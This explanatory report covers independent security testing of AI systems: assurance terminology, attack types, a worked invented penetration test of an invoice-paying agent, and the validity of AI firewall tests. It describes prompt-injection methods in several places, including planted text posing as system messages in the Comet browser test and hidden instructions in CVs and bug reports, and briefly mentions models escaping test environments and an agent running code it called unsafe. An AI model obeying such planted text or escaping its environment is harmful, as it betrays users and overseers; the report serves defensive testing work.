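# Third-party AI security assurance: testing, missing standards and keeping methods current

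## What independent AI security testing is and who does it

Third-party AI security assurance is the work of outside firms that attack, test or audit an AI system and report to others on how well it resists misuse. Their readers are prospective buyers, insurers, regulators and sometimes the public, who have to decide whether to trust a system they did not build. The trade grew out of ordinary cybersecurity, where companies have long paid specialists to break into their networks, and it takes much of its vocabulary from the older business of testing and certifying industrial products.

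Suppose a retailer wants to buy a customer-service agent from a software vendor. An AI agent is a system that can use tools and take actions as well as produce text. This one reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and pays refunds of up to £200. The vendor rents the agent's language model over the internet from a large AI developer rather than training its own. Of the three companies involved, the retailer knows the least about the product, but it will have to answer to its customers if something goes wrong.

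### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard from the two bodies that publish most international technical standards, defines the terms for who does the checking. Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. The vendor does first-party assessment when it attacks its own agent before selling it. The retailer's own trial before signing is second-party assessment, because the retailer has an interest in using the product. A third party is independent of the vendor and has no such interest. ISO/IEC count regulators and consumer groups as second parties because they represent users.

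An outside consultancy that works on the vendor's behalf and under the vendor's control does first-party work by these definitions, even though it is a separate company. Much commercial testing is probably first-party in this sense, since the vendor picks the firm, sets the scope and keeps the report. Even excellent work may give the retailer little to rely on, because the vendor decides what the retailer sees. A vendor can still pay for third-party work as long as it does not control the result, though who pays the auditor remains contentious in the field.

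### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

A security test measures how the agent behaves under attack. The assessor might send it 300 hostile emails and count how many end in a refund the retailer did not owe. In a penetration test, the assessor tries to break in within an agreed scope and finishes with a list of weaknesses. Red teaming is more open-ended. The assessor plays a chosen attacker, say a fraudster with fifty stolen order numbers, and adapts the attack to whatever weaknesses turn up. After any of these tests, someone still has to decide whether a result such as nine bad refunds in 300 attempts is tolerable.

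An audit compares a company's practice with existing written requirements. If a rule requires a human to approve every refund above £100, the auditor reads the vendor's procedures, interviews staff and samples the logs to check whether people follow it. The auditor may never attack the agent, so a vendor can pass even if a persistent fraudster could manipulate its agent. A vendor can also fail because of poor records, even if its agent resists attack.

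Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements. The retailer needs to check which of these the certificate covers. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, so a vendor's certificate against it covers the vendor's management and does not show how the agent handles hostile emails. ISO/IEC also note that a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee. To keep the statement valid, the certifier repeats some checks over time, which is called surveillance, and it can suspend or withdraw the statement.

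Accreditation bodies examine the assessors themselves and formally confirm that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, does this. ISO writes the standards for such bodies, the 170xx series described in ANSI's *ISO management system vs conformity assessment standards*. ISO does not certify anyone itself, and its web page *Conformity assessment* directs companies to outside certification bodies.

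### What attackers do to AI systems

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. In the direct form, the fraudster writes to the agent and persuades it to break its rules. A jailbreak is a direct attack that tries to get past the limits on what a model will produce. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the text in material that the model will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's model to approve it. A fraudster could do the same to the retailer with a line of white text in a PDF receipt. The fraudster wouldn't need access to the agent, only a way to get it to read the receipt.

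Poisoning happens earlier, while developers are building the model. In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters some of the training material, which is easier because developers collect much of it from the public web. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model itself, for example by publishing an altered one for others to download. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe poisoned models that behave normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a square of white pixels in an image. If an agent looks up answers in a store of company documents, an attacker can also steer its replies by planting a single document there.

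Evasion targets a trained model that sorts or recognises things. The attacker alters the input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a car's vision system may read an altered stop sign as a speed limit, or a pair of glasses may make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else. If the retailer's agent judges photographs of damaged goods, submitting a doctored photograph would also be an evasion attack.

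Some attacks extract information from the system. In model theft, or model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to build an imitation. This cannot produce an exact copy, according to research that Vassilev and colleagues review, but what the attacker learns can help prepare stronger attacks on the original. Private data extraction targets the training material, the developer's hidden instructions or, of most practical concern to the retailer, other customers' records.

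Prompt injection can do more damage when a model is connected to tools, because an attacker can make it issue refunds, send emails or run code rather than just give a bad answer. David C advises designers to assume the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP's 2026 list puts prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and excessive agency (giving an agent more power or permission than its job needs) third. For this edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents, and the two sometimes differed. Prompt injection ranked first for the third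 year running, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports relatively few recorded cases. The experts may overrate it, or injection may often be the first step in attacks that are recorded only as the leak or bad payment that followed.

### How it differs from testing ordinary software

Much of the work is still conventional security testing. The agent runs on servers with passwords and web interfaces, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a guide from the same foundation, recommends testing those alongside the model.

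Ordinary software usually does the same thing when given the same input, so one test is enough. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same hostile email can fail on one try and work on the next. OWASP AI Exchange therefore calls for repeated runs and a reported rate instead of a single pass or fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal. If an email tricks the agent 2% of the time and each try is independent, one test misses the weakness 98% of the time and fifty tests still miss it about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). It takes roughly 150 tests to bring that under 5%. A fraudster who can send 500 such emails for free will almost certainly succeed. Longer conversations need their own tests, because an agent that resists the first message may give in by the tenth.

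The second complication is that a weakness often has no simple fix. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack from the 1990s in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which make the database treat whatever the visitor typed as data. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data in this way. It predicts the next piece of text from the words before it, whether they came from the developer or a stranger, so David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will fully fix prompt injection. Blocking known bad phrases fails because attackers can reword them endlessly. Training a model to favour trusted instructions makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. Vassilev and colleagues are similarly cautious about defences across the field, because developers adopt them when they appear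 to work, without proof, and a new attack may defeat them.

A useful test report recommends fixes in ordinary code rather than in the model, because a limit that exists only in the agent's written instructions will not stop a prompt injection. The code might cap refunds, block payments to new accounts, or remove the agent's payment tool while it handles a stranger's email. The assessor can then test these limits separately by sending forged payment requests straight to the system that should refuse them.

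Finally, the supplier may change the model without notice. A company that installs an ordinary software component gets a numbered version and chooses when to upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that hosted models work differently, because the supplier can change the model, its safety rules or the servers while the address stays the same. Suppliers often have good reason to do this, such as blocking a new jailbreak. But a test result describes the model as it was on the day of the test, and the vendor may be running a different one by the time the retailer reads the report.

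In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much outsiders can find out about changes to deployed AI models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one model name, deepseek-chat, for ten documented releases over nineteen months. All nine developers in the sample offered dated or versioned names, but outsiders could not confirm for any of them that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. Six had contract terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read to do so. One person scored the developers from public material and a co-author checked the evidence, so the figures measure what the companies disclose, not what they do internally.

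The gap looks closable. Abraham and Bucknall found one hosting company, Replicate, that labels each deployed model with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the model's contents, so an evaluator can check later that the model hasn't changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes how outsiders can use the word probabilities that some services return with their answers to detect changes as small as a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, return these probabilities.

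### How much the assessor can see

Assessors describe their access to a system as black-box, grey-box or white-box. For the retailer's agent the levels look roughly like this.

| Access | What the assessor has | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send the agent messages and watch its replies and actions | Any customer, or a regulator called in after an incident |
| Grey-box | Also has the agent's instructions, document store, logs and records of tool use | The vendor |
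| White-box | Also has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its design and its training details | The AI developer |

The middle row follows *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), where the typical grey-box investigator is a company deploying someone else's model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by contrast, grey-box access means a partial view inside the model, such as its word probabilities and some internal activity, plus the ability to train it further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, outside-the-box access, for logs, documents and source code. A retailer that receives a "grey-box test report" should ask which meaning the assessor meant.

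The level of access matters because a black-box assessor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends heavily on which attacks the assessor thinks of. Limits on the number of requests restrict testing further, since running a library of 1,000 attacks at 150 tries each takes 150,000 messages. White-box access lets the assessor search for the worst case directly, but it assumes an attacker who knows far more than most real ones do. In practice, the developer decides how much access to give. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists lack of information among the main obstacles that assessors report, saying that clients withhold it to protect commercial secrets or for fear of exposing their own systems. A vendor also cannot give its consultancy access that it never got from the model's developer.

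### Who does the work

Security consultancies sell simulated attacks on clients' systems and advice on securing them. Bureau Veritas Cybersecurity, for example, lists several services on its *AI Security Services* page: mapping likely threats, penetration testing of models and the systems around them, staff training, and a review against the EU's AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 that ends in a plan for closing the gaps. The company belongs to a group whose main business is testing, inspection and certification, so the kinds of provider overlap.

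Certification bodies sell certificates and the repeat checks that keep them valid, and some also sell testing. The British Standards Institution, for instance, examines a system's algorithms, models and datasets, using published technical standards so that its results are consistent and repeatable. Audit firms sell a report on a company's controls, which the vendor can give to many customers instead of letting each send its own inspectors. In Britain, the market they all work in was worth about £1 billion in 2024, though independent assessors account for a small part of it.

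Specialist evaluators work mostly for the developers of the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for those developers, groups the evaluators' work by purpose. Evaluators may check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method, attack the model with their own methods, or provide expertise the developer lacks, for example in biological weapons. In ISO/IEC's terms, that last kind can become first-party work. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that results are hard to compare without technical standards. Even an exact rerun may give a different result because the models' outputs are partly random.

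Government institutes do not sell security testing. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and publishes research, and NIST supplies shared definitions. People from both institutes, a university and the technology company Cisco wrote NIST's attack taxonomy. The institutes' testing concentrates on the most capable models, so the retailer will have to hire someone else to attack its refund agent.

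## Testing an AI agent: one engagement from scope to report

An engagement is a contracted job in which an assessor agrees with a client what to attack, attacks it and writes up the results. The example in this section is invented, including its numbers. A software company sells an agent that reads a customer's accounts mailbox, checks each invoice against the customer's purchase orders and pays it. The agent needs a clerk's approval to pay more than £2,000. Customers keep asking whether a stranger could trick it into paying a false invoice, so the company hires an outside firm, which assigns two testers for fifteen working days.

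### Scope and threat model

The scope is the written list of what the testers may attack. A client who thinks of the product as "the AI" may list only the model and leave out most of the places where money can go missing. CREST, a non-profit body that accredits security-testing firms, launched an AI testing standard in August 2026 that covers the whole system. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) lists the parts, from instructions and data sources to the downstream systems that act on the model's output. The scope for the invoice agent might look like this.

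| Part | In the invoice agent | What the testers try to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The text telling the model which invoices to pay | Can an email override it? |
| Retrieval | Purchase orders and the supplier list | Can an outsider get a false entry into either? |
| Memory | Notes the agent keeps on each supplier | Can one email plant a note that changes a later payment? |
| Tools | Functions for reading mail, looking up orders and requesting payment | Does the agent have permissions it doesn't need? |
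| Interfaces | The administrators' web page and the mailbox connection | Are there ordinary holes, such as a missing login check? |
| Downstream systems | The payment service and the accounts ledger | Will the payment service pay £5,000 without a clerk's approval? |

SRLabs' *AI Security* explains that the consultancy tests configuration and identity first and the model last. The easiest way into the AI deployments it has tested was usually something ordinary, such as a debugging page left on or a service account with too many permissions. SRLabs sells this kind of test, but other testers report similar experiences.

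The threat model describes who might attack, what they can already reach and what they want. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two penetration tests that a team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agents. The team tests both internal and external systems, so these may have been first-party tests. One agent proposed fixes for bugs reported in projects on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The testers considered two possible attackers, a project contributor and a project owner. A contributor can read the project's code and post a bug report, but the agent looks at the report only when an owner asks it to. An owner can also change the code that the agent reads. Either might target other people's projects or the servers that run the agent.

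It also helps to map where data crosses between zones that deserve different levels of trust. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) gives an example. Perplexity, an AI search company, hired the security firm in 2025 to test Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant, before its launch. The testers separated the user's computer, with its cookies and browsing history, from Perplexity's servers, then looked at which of the assistant's tools carried data between them. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) uses finer zones for this type of browser, separating the agent's working context, outside servers such as the model supplier's, each website the user visits, and the wider internet.

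The invoice agent takes in text from anyone with an email address and can send money through the payment service, so the testers concentrate on the paths from that text to a payment. They settle on two attackers, a stranger and a fraudster who knows a real supplier's name and roughly what it charges. The client asks them to leave out dishonest clerks because its customers have their own controls on staff, which is reasonable as long as the report mentions the exclusion. In their other test, of a platform where users build their own agents, Eykholt and colleagues similarly excluded users who deliberately build malicious agents, since that would not be a flaw in the platform.

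### Access and rules of engagement

The rules of engagement set the dates of the attack, the accounts the testers may use, whom to call and when to stop. They also put the client's permission in writing, without which breaking in could be a crime. In the example, the testers send messages only to a test mailbox, the payment service is connected to a dummy bank, and nobody contacts a real supplier. If the testers find a hole that puts live customers at risk, they call the client the same day instead of saving it for the report.

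Testers usually want a separate copy of the system. The IBM team attacked the GitHub agent on a cloud copy, away from the live service. This was a sensible precaution, because the testers used the agent to take control of its server, which could still reach internal storage holding copies of users' projects. Isolation also protects outsiders, since some models have escaped their test environments.

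The client then decides how much to show the testers. IBM's team had the GitHub agent's code and a diagram of its infrastructure. Eykholt and colleagues think a determined attacker could have worked out much the same from outside, so the access mainly saved time. But a client can dismiss a finding that depends on inside knowledge. Testers can answer this objection by finding the weakness with full access, then repeating the attack with only what an attacker would have. The IBM team could show, for example, that a contributor needed only the agent's visible replies to corrupt its suggested fixes.

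Client and testers also need to agree whether the system may change during the test. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a private AI chat service by five testers from the Berlin firm Cure53, who worked a combined 22 days during two weeks of March 2026. Testers and client shared a chat channel, and the client repaired several flaws during the test. Making repairs during a test suits ordinary flaws, which testers can check again in minutes. It would invalidate a measured attack success rate, because the first hundred tries and the last hundred would be against different systems. The invoice company therefore agrees to freeze the agent for the week in which the testers count successful attacks.

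### Choosing and running the attacks

A scenario combines an attacker, a way in and a goal. Checklists help testers avoid choosing only the scenarios they prefer. The actuarial firm Milliman summarises OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, which includes planted content that redirects the agent, misuse of the agent's legitimate tools, and borrowed credentials that give the agent access nobody granted it.

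The goal has to be something the testers can observe. In the Comet test, each exploit aimed to send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server when the user asked the assistant to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. Trail of Bits achieved this with four techniques, in which the planted text posed as guidance on how to summarise the page, a security check, a message from the system, or a request from the user. Some techniques worked better in combination.

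The invoice testers choose four scenarios.

- A stranger sends a false invoice with instructions hidden in the attachment.
- A fraudster writes in the name of a real supplier and gives new bank details.
- An email plants a false note in the agent's memory, which affects a payment days later.
- A request goes straight to the payment service, without the agent, for more than £2,000.

In each case the testers succeed if money leaves the test account for an account of theirs.

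One try is enough to show whether the payment service enforces the limit, but the agent's behaviour varies, so the testers run the first two scenarios 300 times each. They clear the agent's memory between tries, because a note left over from one could affect the next. They also mix in genuine invoices, since an agent that never pays would otherwise get a perfect score.

A fixed set of attacks produces a score that others can check, but real attackers adapt. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, one of the hosts of Gray Swan Arena, a public platform for attacking AI agents, warns that a good score on a benchmark whose attacks never adapt gives a false sense of security. The testers therefore reserve several days for manual attacks, adjusting each attempt to the agent's last reply. They also try to combine weaknesses. Quarkslab, a French security firm, used an automated tool to run a prepared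 set of attacks against a client's application, then combined the prompt injection it found with ordinary web flaws to gain administrator access.

### What a clean result supports

If none of the stranger's 300 invoices gets paid, the result supports a weaker claim than "the attack doesn't work", which is what the client would like to tell its customers.

If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 300 tries is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance shrinks as *p* grows, and the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the bound at roughly 3/*n* after *n* tries without a success, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So the testers can report, with 95% confidence, that this set of attacks succeeds less than about 1% of the time.

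A 1% success rate would still be bad for the client. At that rate, a fraudster who sends 100 such emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one payment. Emails cost almost nothing, and each success is worth up to £2,000. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries with no successes, and a fraudster facing a true rate of 0.1% would have the same 63% chance after sending 1,000 emails. Testing alone can't remove this risk, so the limits in the payment service are very important.

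The client may also learn less from the 300 tries than the total suggests. Suppose the testers wrote thirty different emails and sent each one ten times. The 1% bound then applies to the average success rate across the thirty. For any single email, no successes in ten tries gives an upper bound of about 26%, so one of them could work a quarter of the time and the testers could still have missed it. A fraudster who found that email would keep sending it. Sending more different emails with fewer repeats would test a wider range of attacks, and the testers can then repeat the ones that come closest to working.

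The calculation assumes that the result of one try doesn't change the odds of the next, so it fails against an attacker who reads each reply and rewords the email to improve the odds. The GitHub agent that IBM tested posted detailed feedback even when an attack failed. It was also open to the public, so attackers could practise on their own projects before targeting a valuable one. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. One of the Comet exploits worked only with spelling mistakes that the testers had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the planted warning as fraudulent. Testers using a fixed list of correctly spelled attacks would have concluded that the defence worked.

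Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on every try. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is about 10%. If each failure teaches the attacker enough to add another 0.1 percentage points to the next try, that chance rises above 99%. Nobody knows how quickly real attackers learn, so the testers should report manual testing as effort spent. In the example, they got a planted note to redirect a payment after a day and a half. If they had failed, they could only have reported that two skilled people failed in four days, and that result would also depend on whether they tried the right attacks.

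### Scoring the tries

Payments are easy to score, because a short program can check the dummy bank's ledger. It is better to score what the agent did than what it wrote. In IBM's test of the agent-building platform, the model described some code as potentially unsafe, then generated and ran it anyway. A scorer that looked for warnings or refusals in the text would have counted this as a successful defence.

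The invoice client also wants to know whether an outsider can get the agent to reveal one supplier's prices to another, which the ledger would not show. The testers collect 3,000 replies, too many to read closely, so they give another AI model, called a judge, a written definition of a leak and ask it to label each reply.

A judge may miss a leak that takes an unexpected form, such as a price expressed as a discount off the published list price, or raise a false alarm over a reply that only repeats a figure the attacker made up. Since the replies can contain the attacker's text, the judge is itself open to prompt injection. If its supplier updates it during the test, scores from before and after the update are no longer comparable.

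False alarms distort the score most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 replies are real leaks, and that the judge catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies. It flags 24 real leaks, misses 6, and wrongly flags about 59 harmless replies, so the raw score is about 83 leaks, nearly three times the true number.

People can correct the judge's errors in two steps. First, they read all 83 flagged replies to remove the false alarms, which takes an afternoon. Then they read a random sample of the unflagged replies to look for missed leaks. Ideally, two people label each reply separately, without seeing the judge's label, and discuss any disagreements. If they read 300 of the 2,917 unflagged replies and find no leaks, the rule of three implies that up to about 1% of the unflagged replies, or 29, could still be leaks. A careful report would then give 24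 confirmed leaks and say that about as many more could have been missed.

A faster method is to measure the judge's error rates on replies that people have already labelled, then use them to correct the flagged rate. The corrected rate is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here that is (2.8% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), or about 1%, which is right. But if the testers had put the false-alarm rate at 2.5%, the result would have been 0.4%. When successes are this rare, a small error in measuring the judge can change the result by more than half, so people should read the flagged replies.

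### Severity, fixes and the retest

Each weakness in the report gets a severity rating, so that the client knows what to repair first. Cure53 uses five levels, from "Critical", which means extensive access to sensitive areas, to "Info", which is little more than a suggestion. Firms often add a CVSS score, calculated with a common formula on a scale from 0 to 10, but the two don't always rank flaws in the same order. Heiderich and colleagues rated a flaw in the chat service's handling of Word documents High, with a score of 6.5, and a flaw in how it turned passwords into keys Medium, with a score of 6.8. The rating is partly a judgement about the particular system, so a buyer should also read the description of each flaw.

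The payment service accepts a £5,000 request that no clerk has approved, because the £2,000 limit exists only in the agent's instructions. The invoice testers rate this finding Critical. The email with new bank details led to payment in 12 of 300 tries (4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%). They rate it High because an attacker can try again for free, although many fields would consider a 4% failure rate moderate. They also rate the planted note High, although that attack took more skill.

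The client can fix a weakness, accept the risk or dispute the finding. The developers of the GitHub agent told the IBM team that a user who asks the agent to review a bug report is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers disagreed because they had hidden instructions in bug reports where the agent could read them but the person giving approval could not see them.

Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* found that the testing company's customers resolved a low share of the weaknesses in their language-model applications between 2022 and 2025. The serious weaknesses they did fix took 19 days on average, the fastest of any type of test. Cobalt attributes this to companies fixing the easy problems and leaving the rest, which seems likely because so many of the hard ones are forms of prompt injection.

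In a retest, the testers check whether the repairs work, and for prompt injection they need newly worded attacks. Comet's later history suggests that blocking the attacks in a report can leave the underlying weakness in place. Perplexity's security lead credited Trail of Bits with helping the company close the gaps before launch. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that text hidden in a web page could still make Comet's assistant act against its user when asked for a summary. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, Perplexity made a first fix within two days, and a retest the next day showed that it was incomplete. A test on 13 August suggested that the vulnerability was fixed, but after publishing on 20 August the researchers found that it wasn't fully fixed. This doesn't prove that the earlier audit was poor, since the browser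 may have changed in between.

The invoice client moves the spending limit into the payment service, which now also refuses any bank account that a clerk hasn't confirmed by telephone. The testers return with 300 newly worded emails about changed bank details. The agent requests a payment to the fraudster 11 times, and the service refuses every time. The report should include both the 11 requests and the 11 refusals, because the model is about as easy to mislead as before, and a customer who connects the same agent to a different payment service would lose that protection.

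### A published assessment: WhatsApp's message summaries

Clients usually keep these reports private, but Meta's assessment of an AI feature in WhatsApp is public. The feature lets users send a batch of messages to a language model on Meta's servers and get a summary back. Meta promised that even its staff could not read the messages, and in late January 2025 it hired the security consultancy NCC Group to examine seven such promises. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, report 115 person-days of work by specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI. The scope ran from the phone apps to the protected servers and included the choice of model and its instructions. The reviewers mainly read source code and did some live testing in development environments.

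They made 21 findings and highlighted three. The software hosting the protected machine could have given it extra network connections, through which private messages could leak. An attacker could have kept using an old version of the protected software with known holes, because phones didn't check how recent its proof of authenticity was. And Meta supplied the encryption settings to phones itself, so it could have sent false ones and broken its own promise. Meta addressed all three. By the end of the review it had fixed 16 findings, left one low-risk finding open because of planned development, and accepted the risk of four others, none rated above low. The published report includes Meta's reply to each of the five unfixed findings.

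Bakos Lang and colleagues describe their review as "best effort" and "time-boxed", and say the code they read may differ from the code at launch. They didn't examine the many software packages that Meta's code relies on, or the outside companies that the design depends on, including Cloudflare and Fastly, which carry or vouch for parts of the traffic. Users still have to trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the parts that aren't open source, and not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly.

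Meta also commissioned a second review. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, after twelve weeks of effort. Firms divide and rate problems differently, so the counts don't show that Trail of Bits did the better job or that the system had got worse. But a second long list is a good reason not to treat either one as complete.

### What the report has to state

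A stranger who reads the report months later should be able to tell exactly what the testers attacked and when. The following made-up entries show what the first page of the invoice agent's report might contain.

| Entry | Invoice agent report |
|---|---|
| Dates | Test 2–20 March 2026, retest 7–8 April 2026 |
| System | Agent release 3.4, its instructions and settings, and the dated name of the hosted model |
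| Access | Source code, instructions and logs, but not the model's weights |
| Effort | Two testers, fifteen days, four of them on adaptive attacks by hand |
| Excluded | Dishonest clerks, the mailbox provider, the real bank, the model supplier's servers |
| Fixed attacks | False invoice: 0 payments in 300 tries (upper bound about 1%). New bank details: 12 in 300 |
| Scoring | Payments from the ledger, price leaks by an AI judge with human checks |
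| After the retest | New bank details: 11 requests in 300 tries, all refused |

The report should give exclusions the most prominence, because readers can easily assume that anything it doesn't mention passed. For example, a table in Cure53's report on the chat service shows the outcome of all 19 findings. The client fixed 13, including all three rated High, and declined to fix four, and two were false alarms. The firm concluded that the product met its stated privacy goals. But none of the five parts of the work was devoted to prompt injection. The testers uploaded a hostile Word document that knocked an AI model offline, but the report doesn't show whether text hidden in a document could mislead the model.

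The model's version matters because a hosted model can change or become unavailable. Quarkslab had to build a custom version to reproduce its findings for a later demonstration because the model from the original engagement was no longer available. Testers should therefore keep the full record of each try, including the settings and the agent's replies, so that others can check the scoring even if they can't rerun the test. The report should also name the changes that would make its results out of date. For the invoice agent, these would include a new model, an extra tool, a higher spending limit or a different payment service.

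## Testing AI firewalls: how to tell whether a test method is valid

The company in the last section protected its invoice agent by moving the spending limit into the payment service. It could also have bought an AI firewall, which sits between an application and its language model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Vendors tend to advertise that these products catch about 95% of attacks, according to *AI Firewalls Are a Layer Not a Wall* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of the software company Zuplo. The figure means little unless the buyer knows which attacks the vendor tried and how many times. An independent laboratory can run the test instead, but then the buyer has to judge the laboratory's method.

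### SecureIQLab's test

In March 2026 SecureIQLab, a testing laboratory in Austin, Texas, announced what it called the first independent method for testing AI firewalls. Its *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists 18 products under consideration, including Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, Google's Model Armor and Check Point's Lakera, and allows for up to 20.

The testers build applications on a language model, fill them with synthetic documents and personal data, and install each firewall in its own isolated copy. The firewall inspects the user's message and any documents the application has looked up before the model receives them, then inspects the model's answer before the user sees it. The testers also plant canary values, made-up strings that should never appear in an answer, to make leaks easy to spot. The 32 scenarios fall into three layers of defence and a set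 of harmless requests.

| Part | Scenarios | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 8 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, disguised or multilingual attacks, floods of requests |
| Output | 13 | Leaks of personal data, harmful content, dangerous commands written by the model, invented citations |
| Retrieval | 3 | Poisoned documents, false information planted to sway a business decision |
| False positives | 8 | Security training material, order numbers that look like passwords, very long contracts |

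The laboratory matches its attack scenarios to OWASP's list of risks and to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. A firewall scores 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for only blocking it, 25% for only logging it, and 0% for missing it. This scoring favors firewalls that help a security team investigate, but it makes the average hard to interpret. A firewall that blocks every attack and logs none scores 75%, the same as one that blocks and logs three quarters of the attacks and misses the rest. The second is much worse for a company trying to prevent theft, so buyers should ask for the number of attacks blocked as well as the score.

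Each firewall runs on its vendor's recommended default settings, as most customers would use it. Vendors see their results before publication and have two weeks to dispute them. During that time they can also ask to withdraw, but only for limited reasons, such as the product not yet being on general sale. The laboratory would list a withdrawn product as "Tested, not published". If several products get that label, the published average may overstate how well the firewalls perform.

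SecureIQLab pays for the test and sells vendors the right to use the results in their marketing. SecureIQLab's *Bridging the Security Intelligence Gap* describes four ranks of badge, from Leader down to Upcomer, for vendors' advertisements, and offers custom tests as "brand development". The laboratory therefore does better when vendors like their scores. The scores may still be accurate, and SecureIQLab (2026) published results as low as 36.3% in a test of 12 cloud firewalls that March.

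SecureIQLab (2026) scheduled the attacks to start on 18 May and promised results before Black Hat USA, a security conference in August. *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in the test register of the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), gives 20 July as the publication date. No results appear to be public as of early December. The plan allows for delays while vendors repair flaws, which may explain the lack of results.

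Two related tests by the same laboratory do have published results. In August 2026 SecureIQLab reported on a test of 12 cloud services that protect websites, which included prompt injection attacks. Nine of the services scored 100% against those attacks, and the weakest scored 35%. F5, a vendor on the list of 18, also hired the laboratory to attack its AI firewall with 19,679 test cases. F5's web page shows scores from 95.7% to 99.7% for five kinds of attack. A firewall that blocked every message would have scored 100%, and the page gives no figure for harmless messages blocked by mistake.

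False positives matter because most messages are harmless. Suppose a company's application receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. In the website test, the median product wrongly blocked 9 of 1,452 harmless requests and the worst blocked 275. At the median rate, the firewall would block about 600 genuine messages a day, six for every attack. At the worst rate, it would block about 19,000, and the company's staff would probably switch it off. SecureIQLab's eight false-positive scenarios are therefore one of the best parts of its plan.

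### Whether the test measures the stated threat

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, much like the survival rate in a drug trial. Researchers observe a few hundred patients to learn about everyone with the disease, and a red team tries a few hundred attacks to learn about all the attacks a certain kind of attacker might make. The team therefore has to sample attacks that match its threat model and score them in a way that matches its definition of success.

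A well-known jailbreak study by Chu and others used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, found that some of the requests did not clearly do so. In the political activities category, attacks on two OpenAI models succeeded more than 80% of the time, which Chu and colleagues presented as a failure to enforce the company's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests in that category clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a question has done nothing wrong, so a high success rate on requests like this is weak evidence that the model is unsafe.

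SecureIQLab's plan has a similar weakness in a few places. One scenario checks whether the application converts a database query written by the model into a safe form before running it, and another checks whether the application neutralises code in the model's answer. Both mainly test the application rather than the firewall. If the laboratory's application handles the query and the code safely, every firewall could pass. If it doesn't, a firewall could lose marks for a programmer's mistake.

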